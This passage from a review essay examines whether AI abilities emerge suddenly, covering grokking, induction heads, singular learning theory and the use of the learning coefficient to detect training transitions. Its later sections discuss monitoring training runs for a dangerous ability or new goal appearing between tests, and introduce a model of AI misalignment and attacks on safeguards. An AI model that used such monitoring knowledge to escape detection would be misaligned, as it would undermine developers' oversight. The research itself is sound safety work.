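| Wei and colleagues | Scale of the model | Several per family | No |
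| Zhao and colleagues | Size, seed, training data | Many small networks, two of Qwen | No |
| Sun and Haghighat | Temperature, size | Six | No |
| Hong and Hong | Training time, seed | One | Left to future work |
| *Latent Object Permanence* | Size, along with developer | Five | Stated as a hypothesis |
| *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* | Size of the arithmetic problem | One family of networks | Yes |

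Krakauer and colleagues would not accept sharpening as evidence of emergence either. They argue that, in the science of complex systems, emergence means that a system has acquired an organisation that a shorter description can capture, as when equations for fluid flow replace a list of the positions of molecules. A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient. A computer program may do nothing until its programmer writes the last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent. For a language model, they want evidence from inside the network that a new and simpler representation produces the ability.

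This is a sound objection to the word, and experiments like the copying of attention patterns are a step towards such evidence. The objection matters less to the safety argument, because a developer who is surprised by a dangerous ability has the same problem whether it came from a reorganised network or from the last missing loop.

### Sudden in size and sudden in time

Steinhardt's argument concerns future systems, and people meet those systems by date and not by parameter count. In July 2025 the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

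A rise over fourteen months is sudden by most standards, but it is not evidence of a threshold in model size. Developers can also change a model's training data, its training methods and the time it spends on each problem, and the revision of the test complicates the comparison. Steady improvement could produce the same rise without any jump. Suppose that the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) doubled every month and a half. A score of 5 per cent would become about 17 per cent after three months, 46 after six, 77 after nine and 97 after fourteen. Only scores from the months in between could show whether progress followed such a path.

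New abilities can also arrive slowly. Falling storage prices brought a new way of doing translation, but it took more than a decade. How quickly an ability arrives depends on how sharply it improves with added computation and how fast developers add it. If a model needs a hundredfold increase in computation to go from rare to regular success, it will seem to improve slowly if computation doubles every two years, and very quickly if it grows tenfold every six months.

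Later training methods can also lower the model size at which an ability appears. Google researchers first found that training on written instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Others soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion, beat much larger models in human ratings. A laboratory that tested only its largest models for a dangerous ability could miss it in a smaller model trained later by a better method.

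## Grokking and induction heads

When a score jumps during the training of a single network, researchers can save copies along the way and see what changed inside, rather than comparing only finished networks, as they must when the jump is between models of different sizes. They have studied such changes most thoroughly for grokking, which occurs in small networks that learn arithmetic, and for induction heads, the parts of a language model that copy earlier patterns.

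### Long after memorising

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the design behind most language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the 9,312 entries, with each number shown as an unrelated symbol, and had to work out the rest. Its accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect before 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million.

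The rise looks more sudden on a logarithmic axis than on a linear one. On a logarithmic axis, the flat stretch from 1,000 to 100,000 steps takes up two divisions and the rise only one, but the rise lasted about nine times as many steps.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. In another task, which used permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained the network on 25 to 30 per cent of the table. Within that range, each percentage point of data they removed raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so removing five points would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the two accuracies rose together. *Weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other methods they tried.

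### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network of this kind gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Each step used the whole training set, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) was a single step.

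The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is a whole number k of full turns divided by 113, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. It then combines two numbers by the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

together with the matching one for the sine. Finally it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

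One value of k is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. This network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. If the network had relied on some other method, the second deletion should have badly hurt its performance.

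Once they knew the algorithm, they could follow its growth with two *progress measures*, quantities that improve smoothly before the visible jump. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss with only the five frequencies kept. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training sums with those five removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

| Steps | Stage | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
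|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 steps the scores on both training and test sums barely changed while the network developed the rotation method. Weight decay favours that method because it needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The test score rose sharply only in the last stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Until then, those answers had presumably overwhelmed the new method on unseen sums.

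The gradual change was visible only inside the network. Switching to a continuous metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, would not have revealed it, because test loss is already continuous and still dropped suddenly.

The progress measures are seriously limited because computing the restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies matter, and Nanda and colleagues learned that from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had no general way to predict when the change would happen.

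### Predicting the delay

Others have since looked for rules that predict from the training settings when grokking will happen. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks on modular addition and division in 384 settings. Under the fitted rule, doubling the share of data used for training makes grokking happen about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width speeds it up by only a fifth. The rule accounts for 73 per cent of the variation.

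Kataria also reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which longer training supposedly doesn't help, but the run counts contradict this. At least 164 of the 356 completed runs had a weight decay below 1, and only 59 runs in total failed to grok, so at least 105 of the runs below 1, or 64 per cent, did grok. Some of the failures may also have needed more time, since the runs stopped at 150,000 steps and grokking is slower at low weight decay under Kataria's own rule.

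The useful amount of weight decay also differs between networks. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that when a network of 12,000 parameters was trained on addition modulo 10, two runs in ten grokked without weight decay, about a quarter at 0.01, nine in ten at 0.1 and none at 1.0. Nearly all of Kataria's networks succeeded at 1.0. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a simple statistical model, grokking can happen without weight decay and too much weight decay can prevent it.

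Network size matters mainly because it changes how fast a network memorises. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many widths on modular division, with ten seeds for each size and prime. Small networks generalised without any delay, even when they had room to memorise the table. To time memorisation on its own, Song and Ye gave the networks random answers, which have no pattern to learn. By their fitted formula, a table that would fill half of a network's capacity took about 3,100 epochs to memorise, and one that would fill a tenth took about 37. Larger networks therefore memorise first and generalise later, which is grokking.

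Song and Ye fitted their formulas to primes up to 139 and extrapolated to larger primes. They predicted that beyond a prime of about 168, no size of network would show the delay in every run. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried did. The prediction could easily have failed, though it concerns which networks grok, not when they do.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predicted the timing itself. After a network has memorised its examples, weight decay shrinks V, the sum of its squared weights, at a nearly constant percentage rate, and the network groks when V has fallen far enough. The delay is then about

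ln(V₁/V₂) / (2κηλ),

where V₁ is the value at memorisation, V₂ the value at grokking, η the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and λ the weight decay. The constant κ is a correction for the training method, about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. If V must fall to a tenth of its value, with η at 0.001 and λ at 1, the delay is about 4,800 steps, and halving the weight decay doubles it.

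Truong and colleagues set the constants from a single combination of settings and applied the formula to 26 other runs, whose delays differed by a factor of up to 41. The average error was 18 per cent, about the same as the variation between runs with identical settings. All the tasks were small and algorithmic, and the constants do not follow from theory. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried instead to predict the delay from the learning coefficient and found the expected trend, but the fit was loose.

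### A threshold or a slow slide

A formula in which a quantity falls until it reaches a fixed level suggests a threshold, like the temperature at which water boils. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) at first found such a threshold. For a given task and weight decay, the *weight norm* (the square root of V) at the moment of grokking varied by only 1 to 2 per cent, even when they doubled the share of data.

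They then held the norm at a chosen level throughout training, using the same initial weights and data as in a run without this constraint. The network grokked at every level they tried near the supposed threshold. Each 10 per cent increase in the norm roughly doubled the time to grok, so a researcher who stopped early would have mistaken a longer delay for a barrier. In the paper on predicting the delay, Truong's group had frozen the norm or switched off weight decay in six runs, and none of them grokked, but those runs may have been too short.

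The norm does not fully explain the delay either. Truong and colleagues report that the effect changes in networks with layer normalisation, a common component, and that other researchers have seen networks grok while the norm was rising. But in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already produced grokking on images, language and molecules and removed it from arithmetic, so experimenters can create and remove the delay.

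A long wait followed by a steep rise can occur without a transition. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves this for ridge regression, an old statistical method that fits a weighted sum of the inputs while penalising large weights. Training quickly fits the weights that the examples determine. The other weights start at random values and shrink slowly through weight decay, spoiling predictions on new examples until they have shrunk enough. A small enough weight decay can make the wait arbitrarily long.

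Suppose this leftover error follows a bell curve, with a typical size of 10 that shrinks by 0.01 per cent at each step, and an answer counts as correct if it is off by less than 1.

| Steps | Typical error | Correct on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 21% |
| 20,000 | 1.4 | 54% |
| 30,000 | 0.5 | 96% |

If the network had fitted its training examples within the first hundred steps, a plot with a logarithmic axis would look like grokking, even though no resting state disappears and the error shrinks at the same rate throughout. Before a network groks, its weights often keep changing while its scores stay flat, so it is not resting in a valley.

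### Testing with larger problems

The physicists' test for sharpening needs a system size and a separate control variable. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* uses the prime p in the arithmetic as the size and the share of the table used for training as the control. Training time is not a variable in the test, because the paper compares networks late in training. Its order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is in a few directions.

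The main experiment covered 13 primes and ten shares of data, with 50 seeds per combination. A follow-up extended to p = 397. The curves became steeper as p grew, and their Binder-like cumulants crossed at nearly the same share of data, about 0.39 in the first experiment and 0.42 in the second. The peak variation between seeds kept growing with p, and a formula in which it levels off fitted clearly worse. The paper also lists results that would have counted against a transition, including curves that failed to steepen and crossings that drifted.

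This is much better evidence than a steep curve, but it is not conclusive. The primes span less than a factor of ten. Results for the two largest showed a hint of a first-order transition, but the runs did not split into two groups, as they should if two phases coexist. Training also stopped at 40,000 steps, and grokking takes far longer with less data, so some networks below the boundary might have generalized with more training. Doubling the number of steps would show whether the boundary moves.

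Even if the result holds, it does not make grokking within a single run a phase transition. The result concerns how much data a network needs to generalise, whereas grokking within a run happens over time, with the data fixed. Two other papers add little on this point. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares networks of 0.82 million, 19 million and 85 million parameters, but at only three values of weight decay, and calls its own scaling test underpowered. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a "dimension" of the training process that changes gradually as the network groks.

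### Copying a pattern

Language models also go through a sudden change early in training. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", two attention heads in different layers can together predict "sat" as the next word. The first head marks each token with the token before it, so "sat" is marked with "cat". When "cat" appears again, the second head, called the *induction head*, finds "sat" by its mark and makes it more likely. The induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

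In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They studied *in-context learning*, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, and measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4, and it stayed there in models of very different sizes. A gap of 0.4 means a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

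Induction heads appeared in the same window, which also shows up as a bump in the overall loss. Olsson and colleagues called the whole event a "phase change" and tentatively compared it to melting ice. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text, and a model that copies earlier patterns should make this error.

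Two things that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by changing the models. An ordinary transformer needs two layers to form an induction head. They altered the attention heads so that one layer was enough, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning they had otherwise lacked, while deeper models acquired it sooner. They also removed heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all the in-context learning.

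The evidence was weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did no removal experiments on them, and rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as "medium" and correlational. They also had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so the change could have been less abrupt than it looked.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing all induction heads from models with up to 3 billion parameters, on a task with artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. The experiment shows that trained models rely on induction heads for this task, but not that the formation of these heads caused the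 change during training.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how induction heads form in a simplified transformer trained on a simplified task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the much larger parameter space, and found that three of these account for the appearance of the head. The time until the head appears grows as the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length should quadruple the time. Zeeman had assumed that a few variables could stand in for billions of neurons, whereas Muşat and colleagues derived such a reduction, though only for a simplified network.

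### What the 1970s social models lacked

Training runs can be repeated with different random seeds, unlike the 1972 disturbances at Gartree prison. Kataria retrained ten settings with five seeds each and found that the time to grok typically varied by 8 per cent, which helps readers judge whether a difference between settings is meaningful. The finite-size study used 50 seeds at each point.

No one could hold a prisoner's alienation fixed while tension rose, or remove public opinion from a government at war to see whether it still fought. Truong and colleagues could hold the weight norm fixed, and when they did, their apparent threshold turned into a delay. That result went against the simplest reading of their earlier data, and further observation alone would not have produced it.

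The most important difference is how much is known about the mechanism. Zeeman supposed that something in a dog's limbic system kept the dog at its most likely behaviour, but he could not say what. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies their network used and showed that deleting them raised the loss. A network also comes closer than a nation to meeting Thom's first condition, because training reduces a loss that the researcher specified, although common training methods do not follow its slope exactly. Even so, nobody has needed Thom's list to explain either grokking or the formation of induction heads.

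Loose comparisons have continued despite careful experiments. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, lists grokking with boiling water, magnets and nerve impulses as examples of a "universal mechanism", much as Zeeman did with beams, dogs and stock markets in 1976. Chang cites Nanda and colleagues for the claim that a network's internal representations reorganise "at the transition point". But in their network, the rotation method had formed well before the test score improved.

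## Singular learning theory and stages of training

One group of AI researchers draws on Thom directly. They study how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, and they call their programme *developmental interpretability*, after the branch of biology that studies how embryos take shape. When they announced it in 2023, they acknowledged a debt to Thom's book and called its programme inspiring, though controversial.

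In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite Thom's book and Waddington's work on development as part of their motivation. They treat a network's loss as a potential and expect flat places in it to shape the stages of training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) cite the Crowbar Principle from Robert Gilmore's 1981 textbook *Catastrophe Theory for Scientists and Engineers*, which holds that the level spots of a potential govern how a system moves across the whole landscape.

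In his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) included catastrophe theory in a comparison between AI and steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a committee of the British Parliament looked into boiler safety. Hoogland said that scientists then worked out why such machines fail, through thermodynamics, the kinetic theory of gases and catastrophe theory. Catastrophe theory arrived about 150 years after the explosion, long after engineers had learned to calculate when a beam buckles. But his point that AI developers are again improving powerful machines by trial and error, ahead of any theory, doesn't depend on the dates.

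### Measuring how flat a valley is

The mathematics comes from *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, mostly in Japan, have developed over some twenty years. In a *regular* statistical model, such as a straight-line fit, every change to the parameters changes the predictions. A neural network is *singular* because some changes to its parameters cancel out. If a signal passes through two weights in turn, for example, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. The best parameter settings therefore form flat valleys instead of isolated points.

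Thom's seven forms do not cover such a landscape. He assumed a family of functions without special coincidences, in which unusually flat spots appear only at particular values of the controls, but a network's design makes flat directions common everywhere. Thom classified flatness and Watanabe measures it, but both use the mathematics of singularities. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites Watanabe and a book by Arnold and colleagues, who had extended Thom's list, for the theorem that makes the measurement possible.

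If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the settings with a loss below some tolerance ε lie within √ε of the minimum, so a tolerance 100 times tighter leaves a range 10 times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, the valley floor is flatter, and the same tightening narrows the range only about 3.2 times. The *learning coefficient*, λ, is the power of ε by which the region within tolerance shrinks, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In the cusp example worked earlier, λ is 1/2 for an ordinary valley and 1/4 at the point where the pleat closes, a = b = 0.

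With several weights the powers add up. A loss that curves upward like a square in ten directions has λ = 5, and one that is completely flat in two of those directions has λ = 4. A lower λ means that fewer weights need precise values, so the solution is simpler in the theory's sense. In a regular model λ is always half the number of parameters and so adds no information beyond the parameter count, but in a neural network it differs from one solution to another.

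### When the simpler solution loses

Watanabe's theory describes a *Bayesian* learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates those probabilities as examples arrive, rather than adjusting one set of weights step by step. After n examples, the probability of a setting with average loss L is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL).

Consider one valley in this landscape. The settings that keep most of their weight are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest point, and they occupy a volume that shrinks as n^(−λ). The total weight of the valley is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives its *free energy*:

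F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The valley with the lowest free energy has most of the probability. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, so a simple solution can have lower free energy when there are few examples, and a more complex one when there are many. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 2, and a complex one has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 7. Their free energies are equal when 0.1n = 5 log n, at n ≈ 282.

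| Examples (n) | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Probability of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 72.2 | under 0.001% |
| 200 | 110.6 | 117.1 | 0.2% |
| 250 | 136.0 | 138.7 | 7% |
| 282 | 152.3 | 152.3 | 50% |
| 300 | 161.4 | 159.9 | 81% |
| 350 | 186.7 | 181.0 | 99.7% |

Neither solution changes as the number of examples, n, grows, but the learner's belief moves from one to the other over about a hundred examples. Researchers in this field call this a *Bayesian phase transition*. Its control variable is n, which can be counted directly.

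This is closer to boiling than to the fall of a beam. The valley of the simple solution still exists at n = 350, so this is not the kind of catastrophe in which a resting state disappears. The learner has left that valley because another is now better, which is Maxwell's convention. A learner that discarded examples would switch back at the same n, without hysteresis.

### Polygons in a toy network

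Chen's group tested the formula on a network small enough to analyse completely, the Toy Model of Superposition that Anthropic researchers had devised in 2022. In their version, the network receives six numbers, only one of which differs from zero at a time. It compresses them into two numbers and then reconstructs the six. The network represents each input as an arrow in the plane, and in good solutions the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. The best solution is a hexagon, and a pentagon does worse because it leaves out the sixth input.

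The learning coefficients, λ, can be found by counting. The network has 18 adjustable numbers, made up of two coordinates for each arrow and one *bias*, or offset, for each input. At the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions change the loss and λ is half of that, 8.5. At the pentagon, the neglected arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and a λ of 7. The loss is 0.04819 at the hexagon and 0.06874 at the pentagon.

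Chen and colleagues also included a constant, which reflects the learner's starting assumption that weights are probably small. The hexagon needs larger weights, so it starts at a disadvantage. With all three terms, the free energies cross at n = 601. Without the constant they would cross at about 445, so the simple formula isn't precise at this scale. When Chen's group sampled from the Bayesian learner's probabilities, using ten datasets for each n, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is a successful quantitative prediction of a jump from the geometry of the potential. A crossing at 300 or 1,500 would have counted against it. Below about 400 examples the comparison is less reliable, because it became harder to tell which polygon a sample belonged to.

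They then trained the network in the usual way, by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. The loss stayed level, dropped, and levelled off again, and each level matched a polygon they had already classified. The estimated λ rose at each drop. They call these drops *dynamical* transitions. Fewer than ten of 30 runs showed one, even though the group had chosen starting points to encourage them.

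The two kinds of transition did not coincide. Chen's group trained networks on 1,000 examples, a sample size at which a Bayesian learner prefers the hexagon, but never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that this move may happen rarely, or that a high barrier may separate the two solutions. In the terms of the earlier worked cusp, the Bayesian learner goes to the deepest valley, while gradient descent tends to stay in the valley it is already in. A safety team relying on the formula would have expected a transition that was not observed in training.

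Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, every transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions, but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so λ generally has to rise for the free energies to cross as n grows. A transition in which the loss and λ both fell would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. In the toy model, most of the observed transitions were consistent with it, and two happened at such small n that the calculation could not settle them.

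### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and their co-authors looked for similar stages in two larger networks. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and read pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule, then had to predict the next output. They estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it was nearly level. This produced five stages for each network, though they could identify no change during the last stage of either.

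| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned to predict from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learned common phrases and began to use word order |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Formed heads that look back at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best guess that ignores the examples |
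| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Became worse on unusually large inputs |

Any wavy curve has flat places, so the boundaries mean little by themselves. The evidence for them is that they roughly match changes the group measured in other ways, and that training with other random seeds gave similar divisions. But the group drew the boundaries first and then searched for matching changes among many possible measures, which is a milder form of the problem at Gartree. The induction heads are the most convincing match, because Olsson and colleagues had already defined how to detect them. Many of the stages are also slow, and one that lasts from step 1,000 to step 40,000 looks like a jump only on a logarithmic axis.

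λ did not always rise. It fell while the language model formed its previous-token heads, and fell strikingly in the two late stages of the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues report that existing theories do not account for this, and they leave the explanation as an open problem. They note that a fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy. That is true, but a Bayesian learner would then have preferred the simpler solution from the start, and would not have needed to pass through the complex one. If the loss was falling as well, these stages are the kind of event that the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis excludes, unless the estimates are wrong or the stages are not moves between two settled solutions.

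Grokking raises the same difficulty. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats it as a competition between a memorising and a generalising solution, and derives exact learning coefficients for one simple class of networks. The paper's estimates of λ tracked the onset of generalisation. But if both solutions fit the training examples equally well and the generalising one has a λ lower by 5, the formula makes it about 10¹⁵ times as probable with 1,000 examples. A Bayesian learner would therefore hardly memorise at all, while a real network can do so for thousands of steps. λ may indicate which solution the network ends up with, but the delay comes from gradient descent.

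Lakkapragada found a loose trend among 168 grokking networks by drawing an analogy with the law for the speed of chemical reactions. In this analogy, the change in free energy determines how long a transition takes. In the toy model of polygons, the trend reversed when Lakkapragada changed the method of detecting transitions. The chemical law, however, depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference between them, and no one yet has a reliable way to measure that barrier in a network.

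### Estimates of λ in large models

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only if they know the shape of the landscape, and for most networks they do not. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still deals with limits on λ in networks of only three layers. It notes that an earlier formula sometimes gave results far from the known values.

Researchers therefore estimate λ by moving the trained weights at random, while keeping them close to their starting values, and recording how much the loss rises on average. They multiply this rise by nβ, a setting that controls how gentle the random movement is. If nβ is 30 and the loss rises by 0.2, the estimate is 6. The method works because a direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes 1/2 to the result, and one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes 1/4, just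 as in the definition.

The estimate of λ can depend on the size of the random steps and the strength of the tether. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the usual remedy: try many step sizes and look for a range over which the estimate stays level. In the toy model, Chen's group got negative estimates for the flattest solutions, although λ is positive by definition, but the estimates still put the solutions in the right order.

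In Lakkapragada's experiments, the estimates for polynomials came out below the true value, which is half the number of coefficients. A likely reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are close to zero, so their coefficients barely affect the loss and the jostling moves along nearly flat directions as if they were flat. Some of the polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points they were fitted to. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different polynomials equivalent, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. For a simple network that multiplies two matrices, the estimates had the right shape, with coefficients about 13 per cent too small.

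Mathematicians know the true values of λ at much larger sizes for *deep linear networks*, which multiply many matrices together. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared ways of jostling the weights in such networks, with roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and found that methods which adapt their step size to each weight were the most accurate. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne whose ideas helped start developmental interpretability, discussed an earlier test of this kind with Filan in the 2024 interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He was surprised that such a crude method worked so well, but warned that deep linear networks are less singular than real ones in important ways. He said that for language models "we have basically no idea" whether the values are accurate, and he trusts changes in λ more than its absolute size.

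Urdshals and colleagues looked for a check that does not require the true value of λ. They proved that describing a solution well enough for n examples takes about λ log n bits. For the toy network at 600 examples, that is about 78 bits for the hexagon and 65 for the pentagon. Models with a higher λ should therefore be harder to compress. This was generally true of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For one compression method, storing each weight with fewer digits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

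This is the best evidence that the estimates track something real in language models. But the two measures are not fully independent, because rounding every weight perturbs the network, as the estimation method does, and a solution that tolerates one perturbation will probably tolerate the other. Both measures could therefore agree with each other and still differ from Watanabe's λ.

### Watching for transitions

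The safety argument applies Steinhardt's worry about extending trends to a single training run. While a model changes gradually, regular tests can show where it is heading, but in a transition a dangerous ability or a new goal might appear between tests. Researchers should therefore find out when transitions happen, so that they can examine the model then or stop training. This could also save effort, since understanding each transition might be enough to understand the finished network.

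Hoogland illustrated the saving with a map of zebrafish development, in which cells repeatedly split into more specialised types. He said there are logarithmically fewer transitions than final types, but this is true only along one path. A cell that ends as one of eight types has passed through three two-way forks, while the whole embryo has seven. A single network follows one path, so the saving may be real, but only if the network learns mostly during transitions.

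λ has a clear advantage over the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used for grokking, which required them to know the network's algorithm in advance. Anyone with the weights and the data can estimate λ. In the regression model, it fell while the network was becoming less reliable on unusual inputs, even though performance on typical ones kept improving. An ordinary test on typical inputs would have missed that change.

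An obvious objection is that the loss of a large language model falls smoothly, with few visible plateaus. Murfet replied that such a model learns many things at once. While one structure forms abruptly, the model may be steadily memorising the names of US presidents, which hides the jump. If a model learns 1,000 skills, each in one step that removes a thousandth of the loss, the total curve will indeed look smooth. But it will look just as smooth if every skill improves gradually, so the curve is evidence for neither view. Murfet said he did not know whether transitions matter in very large models, though preliminary results for a version of GPT-2 with about 160 million parameters showed stages similar to those of the 3-million-parameter model.

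If the transitions are local, researchers have to look for them locally, for example by estimating λ for one attention head, with the rest of the network frozen, or for one kind of text. This has already shown heads specialising in small models, but it gives up part of λ's advantage, because someone must decide which parts and which data to watch. It also makes the claim that transitions occur harder to refute, since a transition that doesn't appear in one head may appear in another. Researchers could avoid this by naming the head and the data before they look.

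Forecasting a transition is harder still. Chen and colleagues could calculate a switch at 601 examples because they had already listed the polygons and knew the loss and λ of each. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a developer cannot put an unknown future solution into the formula. At present, developers can only use λ to detect a transition while it is happening or shortly afterwards, which is still useful if they save copies of the model and can stop training. In the language model, the heads that would form the induction circuit had begun to work together before the output changed, but Hoogland, Wang and their co-authors saw this with a measure designed for that circuit, after they knew which heads to look at.

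Singular learning theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner. Hoogland conceded that using it to model real networks leaves "some kind of gap", and proposed to test the theory's predictions on them. Murfet had said that no rigorous argument justifies applying the theory this way. He expected the question to matter less if λ kept matching the structure that researchers find by other means, because λ also describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, whatever the training method.

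That reply defends λ as a measuring instrument, but not the claim that changes during training are phase transitions in the theory's sense. The pentagon that never became a hexagon is evidence against treating such changes and the theory's phase transitions as interchangeable. The programme still has a better basis than Zeeman's models of dogs and wars, because researchers can compute its potential, the loss function, for any weights. During an ordinary training run the weights change but the loss function stays fixed. No control variable alters it until a minimum disappears, so a drop from one plateau to the next is not one of Thom's catastrophes either.

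Hoogland and colleagues had left open whether changes in λ cause changes in behaviour or only accompany them. Later work in the programme relies less on watching for jumps. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measures how parts of a model with 14 million parameters respond to small changes in the training data. It sorts 780,000 such responses into clusters that correspond to recognisable patterns, such as the starts of sentences, and reports that this structure persists in larger models. *Patterning* (2026) does the reverse, choosing training data to steer which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns. Hoogland compared an early experiment, in which a colleague altered the training data to remove a feature, to knocking out a gene in an embryo. Such experiments can test whether the theory identifies causes, because the researcher can predict which structure should disappear and then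 retrain the network.

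## Formulas for tipping points in AI behaviour

The learning coefficient can reveal a change in a network as it happens. Other researchers have tried to write formulas for the point at which an AI system's behaviour turns harmful, which would be of more direct practical use.

### A fold under catastrophic risk

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, cites Thom's book and Zeeman's *Scientific American* article and models AI disaster with the fold, the simplest of Thom's catastrophes. The state variable x is some attribute of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is. The control variable α might be the computing power used in training, the system's "agenticness", or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. Perrier doesn't choose among these or measure any of them, so α is as loosely defined as threat and cost were in the war model.

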